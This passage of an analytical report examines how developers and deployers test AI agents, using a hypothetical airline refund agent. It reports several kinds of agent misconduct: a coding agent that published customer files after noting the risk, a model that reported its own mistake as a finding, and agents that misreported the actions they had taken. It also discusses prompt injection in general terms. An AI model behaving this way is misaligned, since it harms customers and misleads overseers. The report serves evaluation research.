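where *c* is the share of cases that the agent handles alone, *a* is its success rate on those cases, and *h* is the reviewers' success rate on the others. Raising the threshold lowers *c*. It should also raise *a*, provided that the agent's confidence is a good guide to when it is right. The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review multiplied by (1 − c).

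Chatrath and colleagues tried this on a clinical audit. Given a patient's record and a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, the agent had to find the evidence, apply the medical standard and return a verdict of yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". They ran 16 systems on 750 cases, using 375 to choose each threshold and the other 375 to confirm it. The target was 76% reliability, and they assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. Five of the 16 show the range of results:

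| System | Accuracy working alone | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Met the 76% target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

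(The first column comes from the 375 cases used to choose the thresholds, and the rest from the confirmation cases.)

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate when they work alone. With review, GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human reviews, or 960 extra per 10,000 cases. The difference comes from how well each system identifies its own errors. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases it kept, against about 78% for GPT-5.4. Putting Sonnet 5's numbers into the formula gives 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.856. Across all 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would learn very little about how well a system identifies its errors.

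GLM-5.2's result shows why the confirmation phase matters. Its estimated reliability was just above the target, but with 375 cases the true figure could easily have been below it. Chatrath and colleagues tried to avoid such near misses by choosing thresholds that reached 81% on the first set of cases, five points above the target. Over a range of targets, 95% of the rules chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. A deployer that tunes its agent on a golden set and reports the score from the same set has no such margin, and no separate cases to check whether the agent meets its target.

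Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for a different reason. It used only five distinct confidence values, and no threshold between them met the requirement, so every case had to go to a person.

The headline target of 76% was low. Two of the systems in the table were already within a point of it without a reviewer, and few hospitals would accept an audit that was wrong a quarter of the time. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review, which leaves little reason to use the agent. This result depends partly on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which limits any combination of a reviewer and a less accurate agent to 90%. The systems also predate the strongest models now on sale.

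The experiment's biggest gap is that no reviewer took part. Chatrath and colleagues partly make up for this by calculating the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify. That minimum is 68% for Sonnet 5, which leaves a comfortable margin, but 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so even slight reviewer fatigue could disqualify it. Reviewers would also see the cases on which the agent was least sure, which are likely to be hard for people too. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

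Chatrath and colleagues could run each system once and try many thresholds on the saved results, because a clinical verdict can wait for review and the review doesn't change how the agent reached it. But if a member of staff steps into a refund conversation halfway through, the customer and the agent both behave differently afterwards. The airline would therefore have to run or simulate the conversations again for each rule it wanted to compare. The mathematics covers such interventions, but the paper leaves large-scale tests of them to future work. The basic method also counts a $20 mistake and a $2,000 mistake equally, although a deployer can add a limit on severe losses.

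Even so, READY makes deployers state things they can leave vague with the golden-set method, such as the reliability they require and how good they assume their reviewers are. The testbed is open and runs on Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so a company can use it without hiring Scale. *Introducing READY* emphasises that a result applies to one agent in one workflow under stated assumptions, and isn't meant to transfer to another. Scale has started with two healthcare benchmarks and plans others, including one for financial services.

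### Holding an agent to the standard for staff

A deployer can also skip the statistics and ask whether it would accept the agent's work from an employee. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the rubric they would apply to a colleague's work, and Epoch would consider a task safe to automate only if a model satisfied the whole rubric.

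The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because an editor would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. The missing 35% may also contain the hardest part of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length that was too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models, which would have been wrong even if much of the surrounding work was competent.

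Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. Like the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, this difference was surprising, and it appeared on tasks that no public benchmark contained. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people, which should make deployers cautious about using a model as the only judge.

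The failures on every task partly reflect how Epoch chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work, so its own standard did lead to a deployment decision for the one task where a model was good enough.

This approach needs no special software, and managers will understand the result. But it depends on a few experts grading by hand, and a test of 11 tasks would probably miss a mistake that happens once in 200 attempts. That may not matter much to a research group that edits everything before publication, but an airline with thousands of daily refund requests would see such a mistake many times a day.

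### Bringing in a specialist tester

Many deployers lack researchers like Epoch's or statisticians like Scale's, and Singapore tried pairing such organisations with firms that specialise in testing AI. The regulator IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's main report, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, lists 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, about half of them from Singapore and the rest from eight other places. Two firms, Guardrails and PRISM Eval, tested a virtual concierge for Singapore's Changi Airport. Others tested a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an assistant for investigating money laundering, and a bank's tool for writing emails to wealthy clients.

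The pilot aimed to test the complete application, not the underlying foundation model. The AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why testing an application differs from testing a model. First, the acceptable error depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in a customer-service chat. Second, connecting a model to existing data, processes and systems creates more places where something can fail.

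Its clearest lesson was that testing needs human experts. *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports that the organisers found them essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. This agrees with what Pan and colleagues heard from their interviewees later the same year. It also means an outside tester doesn't save the airline much work. The tester knows how to construct an attack or measure a hallucination, but someone from the refund desk still has to say what the right answer is.

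The pilot provides only limited evidence about agents before release. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. More than two-thirds had a person in the workflow, and relatively few used a model as an agent. One of those few was CheckMate's fact-checker, which the firm Advai tested.

The follow-up, AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, has the same emphasis on text. It describes a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications, which at that stage covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. All four matter to the airline, but an agent could do well on them and still cancel the wrong passenger's flight, because none directly concerns taking a wrong action.

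### Why deployers test for themselves, and what they miss

Deployers would still have some reasons to run their own tests even if developers published everything. The airline's best test cases are its past complaints and frauds, which contain personal data and which it would be reluctant to hand over. Its refund policy has to follow the passenger-rights law of each country it serves. Its booking system may be decades old, with quirks that no public benchmark reproduces. Five of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams said that fitting an agent into older systems, with their existing security and compliance requirements, had limited what it could do or where they could use it. One of the five also found a standard benchmark impractical because each client had its own tools and local style of conversation.

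The resulting tests are often small. An agent that passes all 50 cases in a golden set could still be failing about 6% of the time. Deployers partly know this, which is one reason they have people oversee the agent, but many won't pay for a large set of expert-checked cases before they know whether the agent is useful.

Security gets even less attention. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correctness first and mostly relied on restrictions, such as read-only access, to keep the agent safe. Read-only access prevents damage to records but not leaks, and 69% of the surveyed systems (from fewer than 30 answers) retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered security, performance, privacy or other qualities beyond basic function, though open-source projects may be less careful than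 banks. Even if a model did well in its developer's own injection tests, a refund desk doesn't know how its agent would handle a complaint letter with hidden instructions unless it has tested one.

Deployers also can't see inside the model. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, which they could test only by giving them inputs and observing the outputs. A new version of the model could break an agent that had worked well, so one team kept an old model running beside the new one. It is hard to know from the outside which weaknesses to look for. An airline that has read in Anthropic's system card about Mythos 5.1's weakness with unverifiable claims of authorisation can write 20 test conversations to check for it. Without that information, the airline may discover the problem only after losing money.

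## Whether one party's tests can replace the other's

An airline that has read the developer's system card can test more cheaply, because it knows where to look. It might hope to go further and skip its own tests if the developer's are thorough enough. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on its harness, tools, permissions and data as well as on its model.
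2. The developer doesn't know all of these when it releases the model.
3. The deployer can't inspect the model or test it for dangerous capabilities.
4. Some harms are the same wherever the model runs, and others arise only in one setting.

If all four premises are true, neither party's tests can replace the other's, because the developer's tests miss harms that arise only at the airline, and the airline's tests miss harms that the model could cause anywhere. But some premises are less certain than others, and the one about what developers know is harder to defend for consumer agents in particular.

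### The same model in different harnesses

The experiment closest to the airline's situation involves a bank. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) gave agents a 40-section manual and 13 tools that could change a customer's account. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each worked through 156 customer cases in five harnesses. One harness did all the lookups in advance and asked the model for a single decision. Another let the model call tools one at a time, with the whole manual in its instructions. The other three each changed one thing about this second harness. In one, the model had to search for the relevant policy; in another, it was also given a long customer history; and in the last, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect.

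Averaged over the four models, the share of cases handled correctly varied modestly between harnesses, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But Qwen3.8-flash-next got 93.6% right with the reviewer and only 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, which took it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash's scores with all five harnesses were within 2 points of each other. The difference in the harness's effect between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the contrast is suggestive. Still, someone building an agent for an airline could plausibly cause a drop like Qwen's just by moving the refund policy from the model's instructions to a search tool.

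The bank's customers could withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. In every harness, the agents got only 67–71% of the withdrawal cases right, largely because the models miscounted days. The reviewer didn't help, presumably because it was the same model and miscounted them too. Huyut recommends using ordinary code for rules like this.

Safety results can move much further. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, built 212 coding tasks that each contain a risk, such as a software package that secretly sends credentials to an attacker. Every task has a harmless twin, which shows whether the agent can do that kind of work at all. A task enters the safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts, and it counts as harmful if any of four attempts at the risky version causes verified harm. The researchers ran 11 models in up to five harnesses each. Five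 of the models show the range:

| Model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Twins completed in those two harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) | 96.2% and 96.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) | 95.8% and 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 92.0% and 95.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.5% (OpenCode) | 43.6% (Codex) | 94.3% and 95.3% |
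| GPT-5.6-Sol | 56.5% (OpenCode) | 63.6% (Codex) | 94.8% and 97.2% |

GLM-5.3 was equally competent in both of its harnesses but did harm on nearly three times as many tasks in one as in the other. It is an outlier; across all 11 models, the median gap between the best and worst harness was about 9 points.

The instructions that a harness adds may be part of the explanation. Codex's instructions include "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such text. In one Codex run, the user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customer data and that it could pause, but then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously and published the files. In another run with the same instruction, it stopped. The wording can't explain everything, because Qwen3.8-Max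 did more harm in Claude Code than in Codex.

Feng and colleagues switched off the permission checks in Claude Code and the approvals and sandbox in Codex, so the rates would probably be lower with those protections on. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

Capability scores also vary with the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *Position* (2026) lists results for Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench that differ by 20 points or more between harnesses, though these are leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment. When Zhang and colleagues tested four models in each of four harnesses, the best harness depended on the model and the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that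 a harness can also change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score about the same. The airline's average could therefore stay at 95% after an update that breaks baggage refunds.

Some of this variation is chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench fell from 67% to 40% when only the harness changed, but this four-task difference was not statistically significant. A Claude Sonnet model scored 73% on one run and 87% on a rerun with nothing changed.

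The best evidence that harnesses matter little comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which compared six models answering directly and through three harnesses, in 60,112 scored evaluations. The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in safety results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. With two harnesses, safety scores stayed within 2 points of those for direct answers on average. The third harness split each question among several workers and lowered safety scores by 7.3 points, partly because the split removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions.

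These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the question-splitting harness lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The benchmarks grade answers to questions, so they provide little evidence about agents that take actions.

So changing the harness probably shifts scores by less than ten points in the typical case, but the effect is very large for an occasional pairing of model and harness. A researcher comparing models can average over pairings, but the airline has only one, and it can't know without testing whether that pairing is another exception like GLM-5.3 in Codex. This is enough to support the first premise.

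### What the developer knows at release

The second premise is almost true by definition when another firm builds the agent. When the developer released the model, the firm building the airline's agent may not have written the harness yet, and the airline may not have set a $300 limit.

It is weaker when the developer also builds the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product for which OpenAI made the model, the browser it controls, the terminal it runs code in and the connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI could test these parts together, and so could outsiders. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the agency's experts understand the system's architecture, and they later attacked the released product to look for vulnerabilities. A deployer who used ChatGPT Agent exactly as supplied would have much less left to test than the airline does.

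A developer that builds its own agents can know the harness, most of the tools and the default permissions, but it can't know whose files the agent will read or what those files contain. Agents also choose some of their sources and tools while they run. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with memory can differ from one week to the next even if nobody has changed it.

### Consumer agents, where nobody runs the second test

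Dots are always-on personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that each runs on the GPT-6 Astra model and has its own cloud computer, and presents dots as a rival to Muse, Meta's personal agent. Both products are spreading fast. Mark Zuckerberg said Muse had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada after a month and a half, CNA reported (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). OpenAI announced on 2 December that dots were available worldwide on the Plus plan (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

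OpenAI gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. The owner decides which accounts the dot can reach, as a deployer would. But the owner has no golden set or copy of the inbox to test the dot on, and probably doesn't know that a test might be useful. EU law doesn't count the owner as a deployer, because its definition excludes personal use.

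Controls partly replace tests. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users choose which apps to connect and define what a dot may do on its own. They can also add custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Businesses put similar restrictions on their agents, but a business can try out its restrictions first. Someone who writes "never spend more than $50" may not have considered whether a $10 monthly subscription breaks the rule. OpenAI can test whether the software enforces a rule, but only the user knows what the rule was supposed to mean.

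OpenAI can't test every combination of apps. If a service lets each user choose which of 20 apps to connect, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, even before counting differences in what the accounts contain. OpenAI can test the most common combinations with realistic synthetic accounts, release the agent gradually and watch for failures. For consumer agents, then, the developer should do both rounds of testing, because no one else will produce the evidence about everyday use that a deployer such as an airline would otherwise provide.

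Workplaces are in between. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, so a company could become a deployer without having run an acceptance test.

Personal agents will also deal with business agents. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, dots can make travel arrangements, so one may well end up asking an airline's agent for a refund. It might be more persistent than any human customer, and could confidently repeat a mistaken claim of eligibility. Unless OpenAI or the airline tests such conversations, the first ones will involve real bookings.

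### What deployers can test without the developer

The third premise combines a claim about inspecting models with a claim about dangerous capabilities, and the claim about inspection is too sweeping. A deployer that runs an open-weight model has its parameters. Huyut, who works for a bank, chose such models because a European or Turkish bank could run them on its own premises. Having the parameters lets the deployer keep a version unchanged and repeat a test years later, though it doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

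Much safety testing doesn't require inspecting a model's internals. Feng and colleagues tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic by running them and checking what changed. Their full study took 86,496 runs. A deployer interested in one model in one harness would need 1,696 runs, or roughly 90 hours of running time, which a large company could manage. Most of the effort would go into writing refund tasks as careful as the study's coding tasks.

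The airline cannot run dangerous-capability tests, though it would gain little from running them. It also doesn't follow from the premise that the developer must run them.

The airline's more pressing blind spot may be the builder's software. In Huyut's experiment, 26% of rule violations came with a message refusing the customer the action the agent had just carried out. Typically, the agent processed a late withdrawal and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that it was too late to withdraw. The scripted follow-up may have encouraged these refusals, so the share is uncertain. But a supervisor who read only the conversations would have recorded them as correct. To catch such cases, the airline needs the log of executed actions, and its contract with the builder should guarantee access to it.

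### Harms that depend on both the model and the setting

Both kinds of harm in the fourth premise exist, with biological weapons an example of one and misdirected refunds an example of the other. Most of the developer's and deployer's tests clearly address one kind or the other.

The risk of prompt injection depends on both the model's susceptibility and the material that the deployer lets it read. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat, and more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern for coding agents. Ten of the 11 models they tested did more harm when the risk came from files or search results than when it came from the user's own request, although the two sets of tasks were different.

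The airline's expected loss is roughly

attacks received × share that succeed × loss per success

Suppose the airline receives 10,000 hostile documents a year and each successful one costs it $300. If 0.05% succeed, it loses $1,500. If the attacks are in attached complaint letters and 1% succeed, it loses $30,000. Neither the developer nor the airline can estimate this loss alone. The developer can measure the success rate in its own harness but doesn't know how many hostile letters the airline receives. The airline can count the letters and knows its refund limit, but it would need a library of strong attacks to measure the success rate itself, and it doesn't have one.

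The four premises therefore support two rounds of testing, but not the current practice of running them in isolation. The second premise is narrower for agents that developers build themselves.

### What reaches the buyer

Developers of AI agents publish little about their safety testing. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025. Thirteen of the agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

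The four exceptions were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models, so the published agent evaluations were for products whose model developer also built the agent. The 13 business-workflow agents, the kind of product the airline would buy, did worst, with 66% of their safety fields empty, against 44% for chat agents. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many firms "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

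The Index measures disclosure rather than testing. It draws on public information and corrections from the companies, only four of which sent substantive comments. Some of the 25 may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, or may share them with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The Index also leaves out specialised products such as a refund agent, and it is now nearly a year old. Still, unpublished tests are of little use to a buyer who is comparing suppliers and has not yet signed anything.

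Staufer and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that no single party in this chain of suppliers bears clear responsibility. Their example is HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses assemble agents from templates. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer chooses the instructions, the permissions and the events that start the agent. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't examine the model. If a Breeze agent emails a confidential price list to the wrong client, OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer can each blame a choice that one of the others made.

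This is a persuasive description of who can prevent such a failure, but it doesn't establish who has to pay for it. Contracts and courts determine that, and they do so more clearly than a reader of the Index might expect.

### How the law divides the duty

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. For testing, the main ones are:

| Role under the Act | In the airline's case | Main duties related to testing | In force |
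|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer | Document the model and its testing; inform firms that build on it; for the most powerful models, also run evaluations and adversarial tests | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of an AI system | The builder, or the airline if it commissions the agent under its own name | For high-risk systems: manage risks, test before release and give deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy | From 2 December 2027 |
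| Deployer | The airline | For high-risk systems: follow the instructions, assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs | From 2 December 2027 |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models by evaluating the models itself and fining the providers, as The Next Web reported that month. California's law on frontier AI also places its main duties on large developers.

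An amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. Huyut notes that a bank's customer-service agent isn't high-risk under the Act, and the same should be true of the airline's. The Act therefore requires the developer of a powerful model to test it but doesn't require anyone to test the refund agent. Even for high-risk systems, the provider is responsible for pre-release testing, and the deployer mainly has to supervise. The model provider's information goes to firms that build on the model, so an airline that buys a finished agent has no direct claim to it.

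Deployers still answer to their customers under ordinary law. The best-known case involves an airline's chatbot, which only gave information and was not an agent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

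British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

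The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier. But the case closely fits the argument for separate testing. No developer's test would have caught the mistake, because the right answer existed only in Air Canada's own fare rules. An employee who knew the bereavement policy could have caught it by asking the chatbot a single question.

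### Which evidence can pass along the chain

Test evidence supports a claim about a working system only if the test resembled the real use. Richard and colleagues break this down into the thing tested, the conditions, the cases sampled and the measures used. Some of the developer's and builder's evidence meets this standard at the airline, and some can't:

| Evidence | Can it be passed on? | What the airline still has to do |
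|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Yes, for the same model version and safeguards | Confirm that the builder hasn't retrained the model |
| Known weaknesses, such as counting days | Yes, as a list of things to test | Measure how often each one occurs in its own agent |
| Attacks that have worked on the model | Yes, in confidence, since they could help attackers | Run them through its own tools and documents |
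| The builder's test that the $300 limit holds | Yes, while the code and settings stay the same | Repeat it after any change |
| Accuracy on refunds | No | Test with its own policy, customers and booking system |
| Whether staff catch the agent's mistakes | No | Measure this with its own staff |

A finding is more likely to transfer to another deployment if it has held across different harnesses. All four models Huyut tested had trouble with the withdrawal rule and no harness fixed it, so an airline using a similar model should expect trouble with a 24-hour cancellation window. GLM-5.3's harm rate of 28% doesn't transfer at all. Developers could help by testing each model in several harnesses and publishing the range of results. A buyer who saw a range of 28% to 77% would know to test again from scratch, while one who saw Kimi-K3's 37% to 44% could treat the figures as a fair first estimate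 for similar tasks.

Deployers should also send evidence back to the builder and the developer. If the airline finds that its agent accepts a forged supervisor's note, the builder's other clients probably have the same problem, and the developer may be able to reduce it in the next model. The airline can remove the customer's details and send the forged note, the agent's actions and the correct outcome. A developer can learn more from these than from a complaint that the agent is unreliable.

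Some evidence only exists once the agent is in service. No test before launch can show whether staff will still read the agent's refund requests carefully in six months, or how an agent with memory will behave after 50,000 conversations. Richard and colleagues recommend giving each such uncertainty an owner and a defined condition for expiry. At the airline, the head of the refund desk might own the figure for how many mistakes staff catch, and that figure might expire every three months or whenever the builder changes the model.

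## Five things a standard could make common

People who call for a shared standard for testing agents may have quite different things in mind. Some want every developer to fill in the same form, while others want an exam that every agent has to pass. Firms could agree on at least five things:

1. Vocabulary and reporting: what the terms mean and what a test report must contain.
2. Method: how to choose test cases, run them, grade them and analyse the results.
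3. Tasks: the test cases themselves, with their answers or grading code.
4. Pass mark: the result an agent must reach before anyone releases or uses it.
5. Tester: who may run the test and vouch for the result.

Firms can agree on one of these without agreeing on the next. Two firms can fill in the same form for very different tests, or run the same test and disagree about what score is good enough.

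Suppose a second airline launches a refund agent from a different builder, on a different model. The first airline announces that its agent gets 96% of refunds right, and the second announces 93%. A third airline is choosing between the two builders and wants to know whether the first agent is better. How much it can learn from these scores depends on which of the five things the other two airlines share.

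### Vocabulary and reporting

Even organisations that work closely together use different words. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies from nine countries and the EU. *Best Practice*, its July 2026 guide for evaluators, builds on a NIST draft but uses "capability elicitation" for what NIST calls "performance optimization", which means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. The Network also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity.

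Such differences can change what a standard covers. The Network defines an agent as a system that works out for itself how to accomplish a task. In most of the production systems that Pan and colleagues studied, the team had fixed the order of the tasks, so a reader who applied this definition strictly might exclude those systems.

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to settle some of the terms for developers. Its taxonomy sorts safety evaluations by objective and by method. Benchmarks give every model the same replicable tasks, red-teaming simulates an attacker, and most uplift studies use controlled trials. The Forum also recommends repeating safeguard evaluations whenever someone adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. Giving a model the power to issue refunds would therefore call for new safeguard tests, though the taxonomy leaves open whether the developer or the builder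 should run them. The taxonomy has no category for testing whether a refund is correct, because the Forum excludes commercial performance tests.

Reporting standards list what a tester must disclose. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, proposes that all evaluators state at least the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact model or system with its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. ISED also wants almost every score to come with a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

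ISED would have evaluators withhold techniques for attacking a model and part of the test data, among other things. How much they reveal would depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments could see more, and "developers or system owners" may need the details of each vulnerability. An airline that rents a closed model through a builder doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, because it owns the deployed system but not the model. It needs to know about the vulnerabilities as much as the developer does.

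*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most concrete of the three examples, is a standard for how developers report their tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It was written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and it comes with examples of good answers and a three-page template. Developers can use it to write clearer reports, and outsiders can use it to check whether a report has enough detail to judge how rigorous the tests were.

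A report could therefore fully meet the standard and still describe a weak test. STREAM also covers how test results inform a developer's decisions. A good reporting standard would make it obvious when a threshold has no number, as with Anthropic's weapons threshold for Mythos 5.2, but it wouldn't supply the number. Because STREAM so far covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, someone would have to write an equivalent for refunds.

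Suppose the two airlines do so and publish full reports. The first airline tested 50 requests and its agent got 48 right, which gives an interval of about 87% to 99%. The second tested 400 and its agent got 372 right, for an interval of about 90% to 95%. The reports also show that the first airline counted a refund as right if the amount was correct, while the second also required the agent to have checked the customer's identity. The third airline now knows it can't rank the two agents, which may save it from a bad purchase, but it still doesn't know which one to buy.

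### Method

A shared method would remove the difference in grading. The Network's guide is the broadest attempt so far, at least by number of governments. It takes an outside evaluator through a test in order, and most of the steps have an obvious equivalent for a refund agent:

| Step | What the evaluator does | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | States why the test is needed and defines exactly what it measures | "Correct" means the right amount, to the right person, after an identity check |
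| Choose the tasks | Surveys existing benchmarks, reads individual items, and checks their difficulty and whether models may have trained on them | Correct the faulty answer keys in any airline benchmark before using it |
| Design the protocol | Fixes the grading, imitates real conditions, and sets the number of cases and attempts | Write requests the way customers write them, with missing booking numbers |
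| Adjust the system | Tries out prompts and settings on cases kept apart from the final test | Improve the agent's instructions without looking at the final cases |
| Run the test | Starts small, then keeps full logs with the model version, provider and settings | Log every change to the booking database |
| Find the faults | Reads transcripts and looks for bugs, cheating and signs that the model suspects a test | Check whether "failed" refunds were really failures |

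According to the guide, evaluators who compare systems must always grade them in the same way. How each system produces its answers can vary, because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. So the two airlines could keep their own harnesses, instructions and models, as long as they graded the results in the same way. If a language model does some of the grading, the Network wants people to check a representative sample of its grades.

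The last step also gives deployers a use for the developer's published scores. A provider may degrade a model by compressing it to save money or setting it up wrongly, for instance. The Network suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's and investigating any large discrepancy. An airline that did this might discover that the provider was causing its agent's failures, before its engineers tried to fix them by rewriting the agent's instructions.

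A test that follows the method can still be uninformative. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the cases for adjusting the system and 20–30% for the final score, plus a handful for early experiments. With a golden set of 50 requests, that leaves 10 to 15 for the final score. An agent that got 12 out of 12 right could still be failing on as many as 22% of requests. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of cases matters more. It also leaves open what an evaluator with little money should do first, which is the question most deployers will ask.

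The guide's scope is a bigger limitation. It covers existing automated tests, but not how to build new ones or interpret results. It also excludes red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and tests of agents. The Network thinks many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for how to design the harness, the sandbox and measures of reliability.

Among other sources, it refers them to the NIST draft, AI 800-2, which does cover agent systems. CAISI published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it is for technical staff at deployers, developers and outside evaluators, and should also help people who read test reports when buying AI. It has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and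 reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a publication by CAISI and another part of NIST on the statistics of benchmark results.

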